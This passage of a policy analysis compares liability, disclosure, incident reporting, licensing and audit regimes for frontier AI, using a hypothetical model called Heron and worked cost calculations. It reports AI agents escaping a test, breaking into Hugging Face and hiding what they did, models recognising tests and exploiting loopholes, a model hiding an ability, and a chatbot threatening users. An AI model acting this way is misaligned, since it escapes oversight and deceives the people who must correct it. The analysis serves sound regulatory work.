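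Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to developers that put a model on the EU market, but OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models inside the company's own test environment. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If a court instead ruled that the duties begin only at release, the Commission could have strong evidence of a dangerous failure but no power to act on it until the developer released the model. A regulator would have the same problem if developers needed a licence only for release.

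### When a recall comes too late

Tesla could change 2 million cars with a software update, and the developer of a hosted AI model can likewise change it for all its customers at once. Suppose criminals use Heron for two serious attacks a month and the authority needs three months to investigate. If Larkfield hosts the model, a recall limits the damage to about six attacks. But if Larkfield has published Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, people who already have copies can keep using them after the recall.

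An authority can still make the developer and sharing platforms stop offering the files, which slows the spread. It can warn hospitals about the kinds of flaw Heron finds and press software makers to fix them. It can also fine the developer. Under the AI Act, an open licence does not exempt a model's developer from the extra duties for models that pose systemic risks. But none of these measures restores control over the copies, so the threat of enforcement has to change the developer's decision before publication.

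A fine imposed only after a disaster would probably be too small to persuade a developer to install expensive safeguards. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, so the maximum fine is €60 million. If €50 million of safeguards would lower the chance of disaster from 2 to 0.5 percent, they would reduce Larkfield's expected fine by only €900,000. But if the Commission could fine Larkfield the full amount just for leaving out the safeguards, and was certain to notice, Larkfield would save money by installing them. For irreversible harm, checking whether developers meet their duties is therefore much more useful than waiting for an incident. The authority would need to define those duties clearly and inspect the model before its developer publishes the weights.

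If a disaster comes without warning, the authority will have no record of similar failures from which to calculate a rate, but it can still learn from lesser failures with the same cause. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test and coordinated without permission. An authority can justify requiring better isolation and monitoring before the next such test without knowing the probability of a worse attack, because those precautions cost far less than stopping all development. To justify stopping development, it would have to estimate how likely such a failure is to end in disaster, as a licensing authority would.

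## Do disclosure duties need less evidence, and what evidence do they produce?

A government that knows too little to ban an AI model may still have good reason to make its developer publish test results. If the model proves harmless, the developer has done some unnecessary paperwork, but a mistaken ban would have kept a useful product from the public. The results may also help officials decide whether they need stricter rules. California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure laws for frontier developers, and the EU AI Act imposes similar duties.

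### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI models improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting may not bring better tests either, because models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

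In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and asked a group of researchers for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) replied in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. Governments can also use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence.

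Bommasani and colleagues make one comparison with the oil industry. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's own researchers later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The companies did not share evidence that governments needed. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend what they call "trust but verify", in which AI developers publish what they know and outsiders check it.

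They expect disclosure to cost little, because developers already produce much of the information for their own use. A developer also loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and it could give its more sensitive material only to the government.

### When is disclosure worth its cost?

Requiring disclosure can take less evidence of danger than refusing a licence. Suppose a disclosure rule would cost Larkfield $5 million. If Heron is dangerous, it will cause $500 billion of losses, but publishing the test results gives outsiders a 1 percent chance of noticing the danger in time to prevent them. The rule then saves an expected $5 billion, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1 percent. Refusing Heron a licence was worthwhile only above about 1 percent.

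This depends on somebody reading the reports and having the power to act on them. If publication had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing the disaster, the rule would save $50 million on average if Heron was dangerous. The rule would then be worth its cost only if the chance that Heron was dangerous was above 10 percent, which is ten times the level that would justify refusing a licence.

The calculation leaves out what officials learn about later models. Even if Heron is harmless, its test results could help officials interpret those of its successor. But the results must be comparable, so developers must report similar tests in a similar way.

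### Can a demand for evidence delay the evidence?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* goes further and treats the lack of evidence as a reason to regulate. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Poor evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence.

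Waiting for evidence might not produce it, since companies choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. For example, they can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with unflattering ideas. A good safety record can also mislead people. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, the shuttle's nine earlier successful flights led engineers to neglect warnings.

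*Pitfalls* compares calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns of tobacco and oil companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison shows that an industry can exploit such calls, but not that a particular request for evidence is insincere or mistaken. One of the paper's main targets is a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which 17 researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Five of those researchers then worked on the California report, which supports many of the same measures as *Pitfalls*, including outside assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The two sides therefore disagree much less about disclosure than about what would justify a ban.

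*Pitfalls* lists 15 measures that would produce evidence and compares seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures, and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. None of the seven jurisdictions had adopted the measure that would connect disclosure most directly to liability, which is letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

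### Does disclosure lead to licensing?

Some people oppose disclosure duties because they expect stricter rules to follow. *Pitfalls* argues that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. But a disclosure system also makes licensing easier to introduce, because once an agency has a list of developers, a standard report and staff to read it, lawmakers need only add the power to refuse a license.

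US drug law became stricter in stages, but its 1938 reform followed the deaths of more than 100 people, which explain the change better than bureaucratic habit does. If disclosure revealed a similar danger in AI models, moving to licensing might be the right response.

A more immediate worry for developers is that a published result could lead to an improvised restriction, like the directive that suspended Fable 5 over a single jailbreak. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which findings would justify which restrictions. People who expect a dangerous ability next year and people who doubt it will appear soon could both agree to such a rule, because the restriction would apply only if tests found the ability.

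### What the rules require

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties.

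| Rule | What large developers disclose | Who checks | What triggers an incident report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public safety framework; public report on each new model, including risk assessments; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a catastrophe; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
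| New York, RAISE Act | Public safety framework; public report on each new model | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Broadly similar to California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework and model reports to the Commission's AI Office; public summaries where necessary | AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

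None of these rules makes developers wait for approval. Under the EU code, a developer has 2 days to make a first report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Companies may not report incidents even when the law requires it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation. If reporting an incident would cost Larkfield $30 million in lost customers, that fine would not be enough to make it report, even if the state was certain to find out. The AI Act's maximum fine, $60 million for a company with a turnover of $2 billion, would be enough if Larkfield thought the chance of detection was above 50 percent. Whistleblowers matter because employees may be the only people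 who know about an unreported incident.

The US Constitution may also limit what states can require. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not too burdensome. The number of security holes Heron found would probably qualify, but Larkfield's opinion of how likely Heron is to cause a catastrophe might not, even though a regulator would find that opinion more useful.

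### Would developers have had to report the 2026 attacks?

Whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face depends on how California's SB 53 defines an incident. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and no injuries were reported. The clause on deception might apply, because the agents tried to hide what they had done. That clause excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, but the exclusion probably would not help OpenAI, because it was testing cyber abilities. Even if the clause applies, OpenAI would have to report the deception only if it showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and the company would make that judgement first. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

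Many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general could therefore fall outside the duty to report. The EU code includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, but that would matter here only if the AI Act covers models still in testing.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of reportable events and widening it as officials learn, because broad definitions have led to too many trivial reports in other systems. This is sensible, but a narrow definition need not require an injury. California could add one category for AI agents that enter an outside organisation's systems without permission. Such events would probably be few enough for officials to read every report.

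They also suggest that developers who test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary could be exempt from some mandatory reporting. For frontier AI this would be a mistake, because tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, and incident reports are one of the few ways to discover the ones they missed.

Even when a developer reports an incident, outsiders may learn little. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The fullest accounts of the Hugging Face attack came from documents that OpenAI chose to publish and from METR's independent investigation. But confidentiality can make people more willing to report, which is why NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. A state could similarly keep an AI developer's report confidential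 while leaving the underlying logs available to courts.

### What companies have published so far

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These explain how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, and often name a level of ability at which it will add safeguards. A regulator can check whether the company did what its framework promised, but cannot assume that the promises were adequate, because the company wrote them.

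SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. If Larkfield promises to test every model against a copy of a hospital network for 200 hours, an official can easily tell whether it did. If it promises "appropriate testing", almost any testing would comply. Lawmakers could prevent vague frameworks by specifying what a framework must contain, but they would have to update the requirements as tests became obsolete.

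Companies also define danger differently. In early 2025, Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. One of Google's thresholds was a model that could cut the cost of serious cyberattacks about tenfold. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level, meaning that a later version might reach the threshold within months. The warning was useful to officials deciding when to prepare, but they could not use it to judge whether Google's model was more dangerous than Anthropic's.

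Voluntary disclosure before these laws left large gaps. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, scored 14 developers on what they made public. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what they did to reduce those risks, and only 15 percent for the effects of their models in use. SB 53 should most improve disclosure about reducing risks, since its frameworks and model reports cover precautions. It does much less to increase disclosure about ordinary use, and an authority would need that data to calculate how often a model fails.

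A regulator can therefore rely on these documents to decide which developer to inspect and what to ask. A court can use them as evidence of what a developer foresaw and what precautions it considered feasible. Neither should treat a reassuring summary as proof of safety, because a company may take a weak test as stronger evidence of safety than it is, as Reflection did with its trial of Beam.

### Outside verifiers

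In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on who may check AI developers' claims. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

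The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is more modest than that suggests. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. A verifier can accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rule stops a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but not from choosing a more lenient verifier next time.

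SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before they develop or release a model, so it falls well short of licensing. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would require the largest developers to hire a verifier.

The law defines an audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could confirm that Larkfield ran the hospital test it had promised, but the auditor would also need to examine separately whether the test would have detected a dangerous ability. Verifiers must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance, funding and any changes to their application, but the law does not require them to include their findings about particular models. The first reports are due no sooner than a year after designation.

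SB 813 changed considerably before it passed. An early version covered lawsuits over injuries or property damage. If an approved private body had certified a model before it caused the harm, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The victim would have had to show otherwise, even though no test can reliably rule out rare dangers.

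Under the signed law, the fact that a company was audited against an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. Larkfield could therefore tell a jury that it had hired a verifier, and the hospital could reply that the verifier never tested Heron against a hospital network. This is a better use of the evidence, because a jury can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one.

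Developers also control what other outsiders can test. Many companies' terms of service prohibit methods that safety researchers use, such as jailbreaks, and researchers who break the terms can lose access or face legal action. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea. Thousands of independent testers could try far more attacks than a developer's staff and a few paid verifiers, and the developer would not choose them.

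### Do lawsuits discourage testing?

A developer's own tests can help a victim prove that the developer knew about a danger, so companies that fear lawsuits might test less or write less down. *Pitfalls* quotes a 2016 guide warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could help a plaintiff. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a California appeals court upheld damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The jurors had seen evidence from Ford's own crash tests.

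This shows that companies have a motive to avoid creating records, but not how often AI developers act on it. The largest developers have published many worrying test results while facing dozens of lawsuits, which suggests that this motive has not stopped them from testing, although outsiders cannot know how many tests they chose not to run.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Heron has a certain weakness, which would create a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion attack. A free test would reveal the weakness, and Larkfield could then halve the chance of an attack. But if an attack still happened, the test record would raise the victims' chance of winning in court from 30 to 80 percent. The table also includes a case in which the law requires the test and skipping it would hurt Larkfield in court as much as the record would.

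| Larkfield's choice | Expected harm | Chance that victims win | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, with no duty to test | $20 million | 30% | $6 million |
| Test | $10 million | 80% | $8 million |
| No test, despite a duty to test | $20 million | 80% | $16 million |

Without a disclosure duty, Larkfield saves $2 million by not running a free test that would halve the expected harm, but with the duty it saves $8 million by running the test. Figueroa and colleagues found that fines can similarly discourage a company from researching harm, since the research may only give the regulator proof against it.

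Bommasani and colleagues expect openness to reduce lawsuits against careful companies, because those companies could show that they followed good practice. This would give Larkfield more reason to test. If a record of finding the weakness and acting on it raised the victims' chance of winning only to 50 percent, Larkfield's expected damages after the test would be $5 million, and it would run the test even without a duty. Courts could encourage such testing by giving credit to a developer that found a problem and made a reasonable effort to fix it.

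A duty to test has to specify how good the test must be. Otherwise Larkfield could choose one that was unlikely to find the weakness, and then have a clean record and a defence in court. SB 53 makes developers describe their assessments but largely lets them choose the tests. An outside verifier could judge whether those tests were adequate, if a developer chose to hire one.

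## How can the modes be combined, and what research does each combination need?

Lawmakers can combine the modes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports an October 2026 proposal by a House Democrat to make it easier for victims to sue developers. If Congress adopted both ideas, it would have to decide whether people could still sue a developer after the government had approved its model.

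### Should approval protect a company from lawsuits?

The US Supreme Court has answered this question differently for drugs and medical devices. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, a musician who lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not rule out that method of injection. The Court voted six to three to let Levine keep her damages, because the manufacturer, Wyeth, could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The majority also noted that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their own products.

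In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that he could not sue over its design or label, because the FDA had approved both. The statute on medical devices stops states from adding safety requirements that differ from the federal ones, an effect lawyers call pre-emption. Patients can still sue if a device maker breaks the FDA's rules. The statute on prescription drugs has no pre-emption clause.

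The depth of the review also matters. The FDA spent about 1,200 hours on each application like Medtronic's. Most devices reach the market after a much shorter check of whether they resemble an existing device, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court let a patient sue over a device cleared this way. An AI licence based on a few weeks of testing would be closer to the shorter check. AI developers can improve their safeguards at any time, as Wyeth could have improved its warning, so approval is a weak reason to excuse them from doing so.

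Drug companies have a narrower defence, which the Court explained in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019). A company can defeat a claim about a missing warning if it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA made clear that it would reject the warning. A similar rule for AI would protect Larkfield only if it had told the regulator about a danger and the regulator had refused to allow a precaution against it. This would give Larkfield a reason to disclose worrying results.

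Henry and colleagues favour pre-emption only for products with large benefits to others. They note the opposing argument that lawsuits make companies disclose dangers and withdraw harmful drugs sooner, but they also cite evidence that lawsuits drove the morning-sickness drug Bendectin off the market in 1983. In *Daubert*, the families could not prove that Bendectin had caused birth defects. The threat of lawsuits can therefore remove a product even when the evidence against it is poor.

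The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing certain new duties on AI developers but preserve generally applicable law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Ordinary negligence claims would therefore probably survive. A developer could still argue that a particular claim conflicted with federal policy. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between safety devices. It did so even though the statute said meeting federal standards did not exempt a company from liability.

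### Private certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025), who later advised the White House on AI, proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one and undergo an annual audit. If the developer met that body's standards, victims could not sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

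The developer would lose this safe harbour if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The safe harbour would not cover violations of statutes, such as consumer protection law, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. The hospital in the Heron example would lose its claim because criminals misused the model, but Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over agents that escaped from OpenAI's own test. Claims by the families of chatbot users are harder to classify, because a person who follows a chatbot's advice has not obviously misused it.

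Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that an AI developer likewise cannot be responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose technology. He doubts that foreseeability would limit a developer's liability much, because people use intelligence in everything they do. He also cites estimates that victims receive about half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

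The comparison with telephones is weaker when an AI model does much of the criminal's work. A phone company only carries a fraudster's words, but Heron might find a flaw in a hospital's network and write a program to exploit it.

Developers could keep ordinary liability if they preferred it, and Ball sees their choice as a market test of the two systems. But the choice would mainly show which system costs developers less, because future victims would have no say in it. To discourage developers from picking the most lenient certifier, the commission could revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients. That is a strong incentive if the certifier is small, but officials may hesitate to revoke the licence of one that covers most of the industry, because so many companies would lose protection at once.

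### What evidence would a safe harbour remove?

Victims who cannot sue also cannot use discovery to get a developer's records. Ball's exception for recklessness would not fully solve this, because a victim may need those records to show that the developer was reckless. If judges dismissed claims as soon as a developer produced its certificate, that evidence might never come out.

Courts would also estimate fewer losses. Ball suggests lawmakers could limit the safe harbour to incidents that do less than, for example, $500 million of damage. He concedes in a footnote that damage is hard to estimate without litigation, so the law would have to appoint a neutral party to estimate it. The limit also has an awkward effect on incentives. If Larkfield could pay at most $2 billion, the law would protect it from a $40 million claim, which it could easily pay, but expose it to a $10 billion claim, which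 it couldn't pay in full.

Ball expects that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by the number of harmful incidents linked to their clients. When incidents are rare, this comparison would take years. Suppose two certifiers' clients have equal usage, but one group has four incidents and the other has eight. Even if the certifiers were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 39 percent of the time.

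Lawmakers could bar lawsuits and still preserve some of the evidence that lawsuits would produce. They could require developers to keep their records and give certifiers everything a court could have demanded. They could also pay victims from a fund that publishes anonymised details of each claim.

The March 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill on AI verifiers, would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by certified AI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, legislators had replaced the immunity with a presumption of reasonable care (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The bill did not pass that year, and its supporters told Axios that the next version would change the type of protection (*Bill spotlight*, 2025).

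Under the signed law, an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. The court keeps its access to the developer's files, but developers have less reason to hire a verifier. TechNet, an industry group, had complained in January 2026 that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to a Senate floor analysis. Lawmakers may have to offer more protection to get companies to take part in voluntary audits, but they don't have to offer any if the law requires audits.

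### Moving a model from disclosure to approval

A law could also use the modes in stages, as the EU's REACH regulation does for chemicals. Every frontier developer would have disclosure duties, but would need approval only after a test result or incident that the law specifies. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general idea. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, its developer must delay development or release until specified protections are in place. A staged law could also have a public authority decide whether those protections are good enough.

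Anthropic has moved in this direction. In 2024 it expected the law eventually to require outside testing but said it was not obvious which standards would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside tests of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government would block or reverse a release that did not meet "high standards of safety", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The computing threshold is a clear trigger for testing, but the published passages do not give a failing score, so the safety standard cannot yet serve as a trigger for blocking a model.

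Suppose lawmakers required approval for any model that found at least 60 of the 100 security holes in Larkfield's test. Heron found 50, so Larkfield could release it under the disclosure rules. If the trend continued, Larkfield's next model would probably find more than 60. Larkfield would know this a year ahead and could start building safeguards.

The people involved should agree on the trigger before anyone knows the next model's score, because afterwards Larkfield would want a threshold just above that score and its rivals might want one just below. The legislature should decide what happens when a model reaches the threshold, because that is a political choice about who bears the risk. Technical experts should define the test, and they need to include people who disagree about the danger. According to GovBuddy, SB 813 already requires California to include AI safety experts and engineers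 from competing AI companies in working groups on audit standards. A similar group could design a trigger, though California has not given its groups that job.

The developer should not be the only one to run the test, because a low score would spare it the approval process. The law would therefore need independent testers, but business groups in California have called the existing field of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". The test also has to be long enough. A model that can find 65 percent of such security holes has about a 12 percent chance of scoring below 60 percent on a test with a hundred of them, and well under a 1 percent chance on a test with a thousand.

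An incident could also trigger an approval requirement. For example, a developer might need permission for further tests of an agent after one of its agents enters an outside organisation's systems. Developers would have a strong reason to report less if only their own reports counted, so incidents that victims or researchers discover should count too. Developers should also face worse consequences for hiding an incident than for reporting it. Lawmakers should also decide when the approval requirement would end, such as when every competing model has the same ability.

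### Matching the mode to the harm

Five questions help choose a starting point. If harm has occurred and investigators can trace it to a model, a court or enforcer has something to examine. Damages work best when the developer can compensate the victims. If nobody can undo the harm, acting afterwards is much less useful. Approval depends on a test that can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The table applies these questions to three harms.

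| Question | Harm to a chatbot user | Agent's intrusion into another organisation | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the harm occurred? | Yes, though developers dispute their role | Yes | No publicly known attack |
| Can investigators trace it to a model? | Partly | Usually, if the developer kept logs | Often not |
| Can the developer compensate victims? | Usually, though money cannot replace a life | Usually | Not after a large attack |
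| Can anyone undo it? | Not a death | Partly | No |
| Does a valid test exist? | For the model's answers, not for their effect on users | For some unauthorised behaviour | For some abilities, not for the chance of an attack |
| Best starting point | Liability, with disclosure of usage data | Incident reporting and enforcement, with liability | Compulsory tests and safeguards, with approval above a trigger |

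Some of these answers matter more than others. For biological weapons, approval before release makes sense even though the tests are weak, because a large attack could not be undone or compensated for. Since weak tests cannot prove that the chance of an attack is below a certain level, and nothing else can either, regulators could instead ask for proof that safeguards resist skilled attackers.

Reasonable people would fill some cells differently. OpenAI would probably say that investigators can't trace a suicide to ChatGPT, while a bereaved family would point to the chat logs. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that such disputes are hard to settle because many things affect a person's mental health, and often only the platform has the data on how the person used it. If tracing is usually impossible, lawsuits will leave most victims without compensation, so rules on chatbot design and access to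 usage data would matter more.

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the dispute is over whether anyone can undo the harm. A hospital can restore its computers from backups, but it cannot make stolen medical records private again. Someone who worries mainly about disrupted computers might accept enforcement afterwards, while someone who worries about stolen records would want an authority to check a developer's test environment before dangerous agents run in it.

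People also disagree about whether biology has a valid test, because AI helped novices far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. A written test may be good enough for licensing if planning is the obstacle for most would-be attackers, but its results are much less informative if the obstacle is laboratory skill.

The five questions don't cover how quickly harm occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure may leave little time to respond, whereas a biased lending system causes harm more slowly. Even if investigators can trace an intrusion and the developer can pay for the damage, a regulator may still want safeguards in place beforehand.

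### What a licensing authority needs

Researchers working for a licensing authority should set the threshold before they see any results. If they compare a harmless model with a control group on 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. A developer could also pick the one measure on which a dangerous model looks harmless.

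The researchers should also state how often their test misses a dangerous model. They could estimate this by trying the test on models trained in the dangerous skill. In the earlier calculation for Heron, a test had to catch 83 percent of dangerous models for a clean result to justify approval. If a test catches all 17 of the models it is tried on, officials can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 83 percent of such models. If the possible loss were $5 trillion and the test had to catch 98.3 percent, the same confidence would require catching about 175 models without a miss.

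Those calculations assume that the trained models are independent examples and resemble the dangerous models officials might encounter. Seventeen slightly different copies of one model would provide much less evidence. A model that learned to hide its ability might also pass a test that detects every one of the trained models.

### What a court needs

An expert witness can rerun a chatbot conversation only if somebody has kept the original model, its instructions and the messages. Developers can keep copies of retired models for years without keeping every user's messages. Lawmakers could require developers to keep these copies and to let users save complete records of their own conversations.

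The expert should run the conversation both with and without the suspected cause. Suppose a chatbot with a hidden instruction to please its users advises a patient to stop her medication in 120 of 200 reruns, but in only 20 of 200 when the instruction is removed. The instruction makes the advice six times as common (R = 6), so the formula (R − 1)/R gives about an 83 percent chance that the chatbot would not have given the advice without the instruction.

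That is strong evidence about the chatbot's answer, though not about what the patient would have done without it. The expert should also report how often independent graders disagree about which answers are dangerous, because errors in grading could change both counts.

### What an enforcer needs

An enforcer needs usage figures that measure the same activity as its incident counts. For example, it should compare intrusions by agents with the number of agent sessions, because comparing them with the total number of chatbot users would make agents look safer than they are. Researchers also need to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

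Comparing two independent lists of intrusions can give an estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose developers report 40 intrusions, outside researchers find 30, and 12 are on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the 30 that the researchers found, or 40 percent. If they also reported 40 percent of all intrusions, the total is 40/0.4, or 100. The two lists together contain 58 different intrusions, so 42 are missing from both.

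This estimate is too low if some incidents are especially easy for everyone to find. For example, an attack that shuts down a hospital is likely to be on both lists, while a quiet theft of data may be on neither. Researchers should therefore make separate estimates for different kinds of incident.

### What a legislature needs

Legislators want to know whether a problem is growing, so researchers should repeat the same measurement with the same definitions. Even simple counts can differ. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills and 131 new laws in 2025, while Curl and Rozenshtein give figures of more than 1,200 and almost 150. The industry group published its figures in November 2025, so the date may explain part of the gap. A legislator who read the two counts as a trend could mistake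 a difference in method for growth.

Definitions of incidents matter even more. If a state first counts only injuries and then adds every unauthorised intrusion, its total will rise even if AI agents behave as before. Researchers should publish the count under both definitions for at least a year. Similarly, when a capability test becomes too easy, they should run the old and new tests on the same several models before retiring the old one.

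### Choosing between two studies

Suppose a public research fund has $2 million and can pay for one of two studies of Heron before its release. The first would repeat the 2025 biology trial with 153 novices. The second would use computer-based tests that flag 95 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. Officials think there is a 5 percent chance that Heron would double novices' success in the laboratory. They should approve Heron only if that chance is below about 1 percent.

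The first study has only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling, so finding no effect would lower the chance of danger only to 3.4 percent, and officials should still refuse a licence. They should also refuse if the study found an effect. Scientists might learn a great deal from the study, but it could not change this decision.

Heron has about an 86 percent chance of passing the computer-based tests. If it passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.3 percent and officials should approve it. With the earlier figures of $5 billion in benefits and $500 billion in losses, the second study is worth about $3 billion to society on average, after subtracting the harm from dangerous models that it misses. The fund should choose the second study if the 95 percent figure is reliable. To be 95 percent confident in that figure, the test's designers would need to have caught 59 dangerous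 models in a row.

A larger laboratory trial could change the decision. With about 290 people in each group, it would have an 85 percent chance of detecting a doubling. If it found no effect, the chance of danger would fall to 0.8 percent, just low enough for approval. At the 2025 trial's cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $7 million, which is small compared with what is at stake. But it could take more than a year, and by then Larkfield would probably want to release a different model.

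The choice would be different for a legislature that had agreed to require approval of the most capable models if a trial showed that AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Even the small trial could then change the law, while the computer-based tests could not. On the same assumptions, the small trial would have about a 6.6 percent chance of triggering the requirement. Nearly three-quarters of those results would be false alarms, but a 27 percent chance that the danger is real is reason enough to require approval while researchers repeat the trial with more people.
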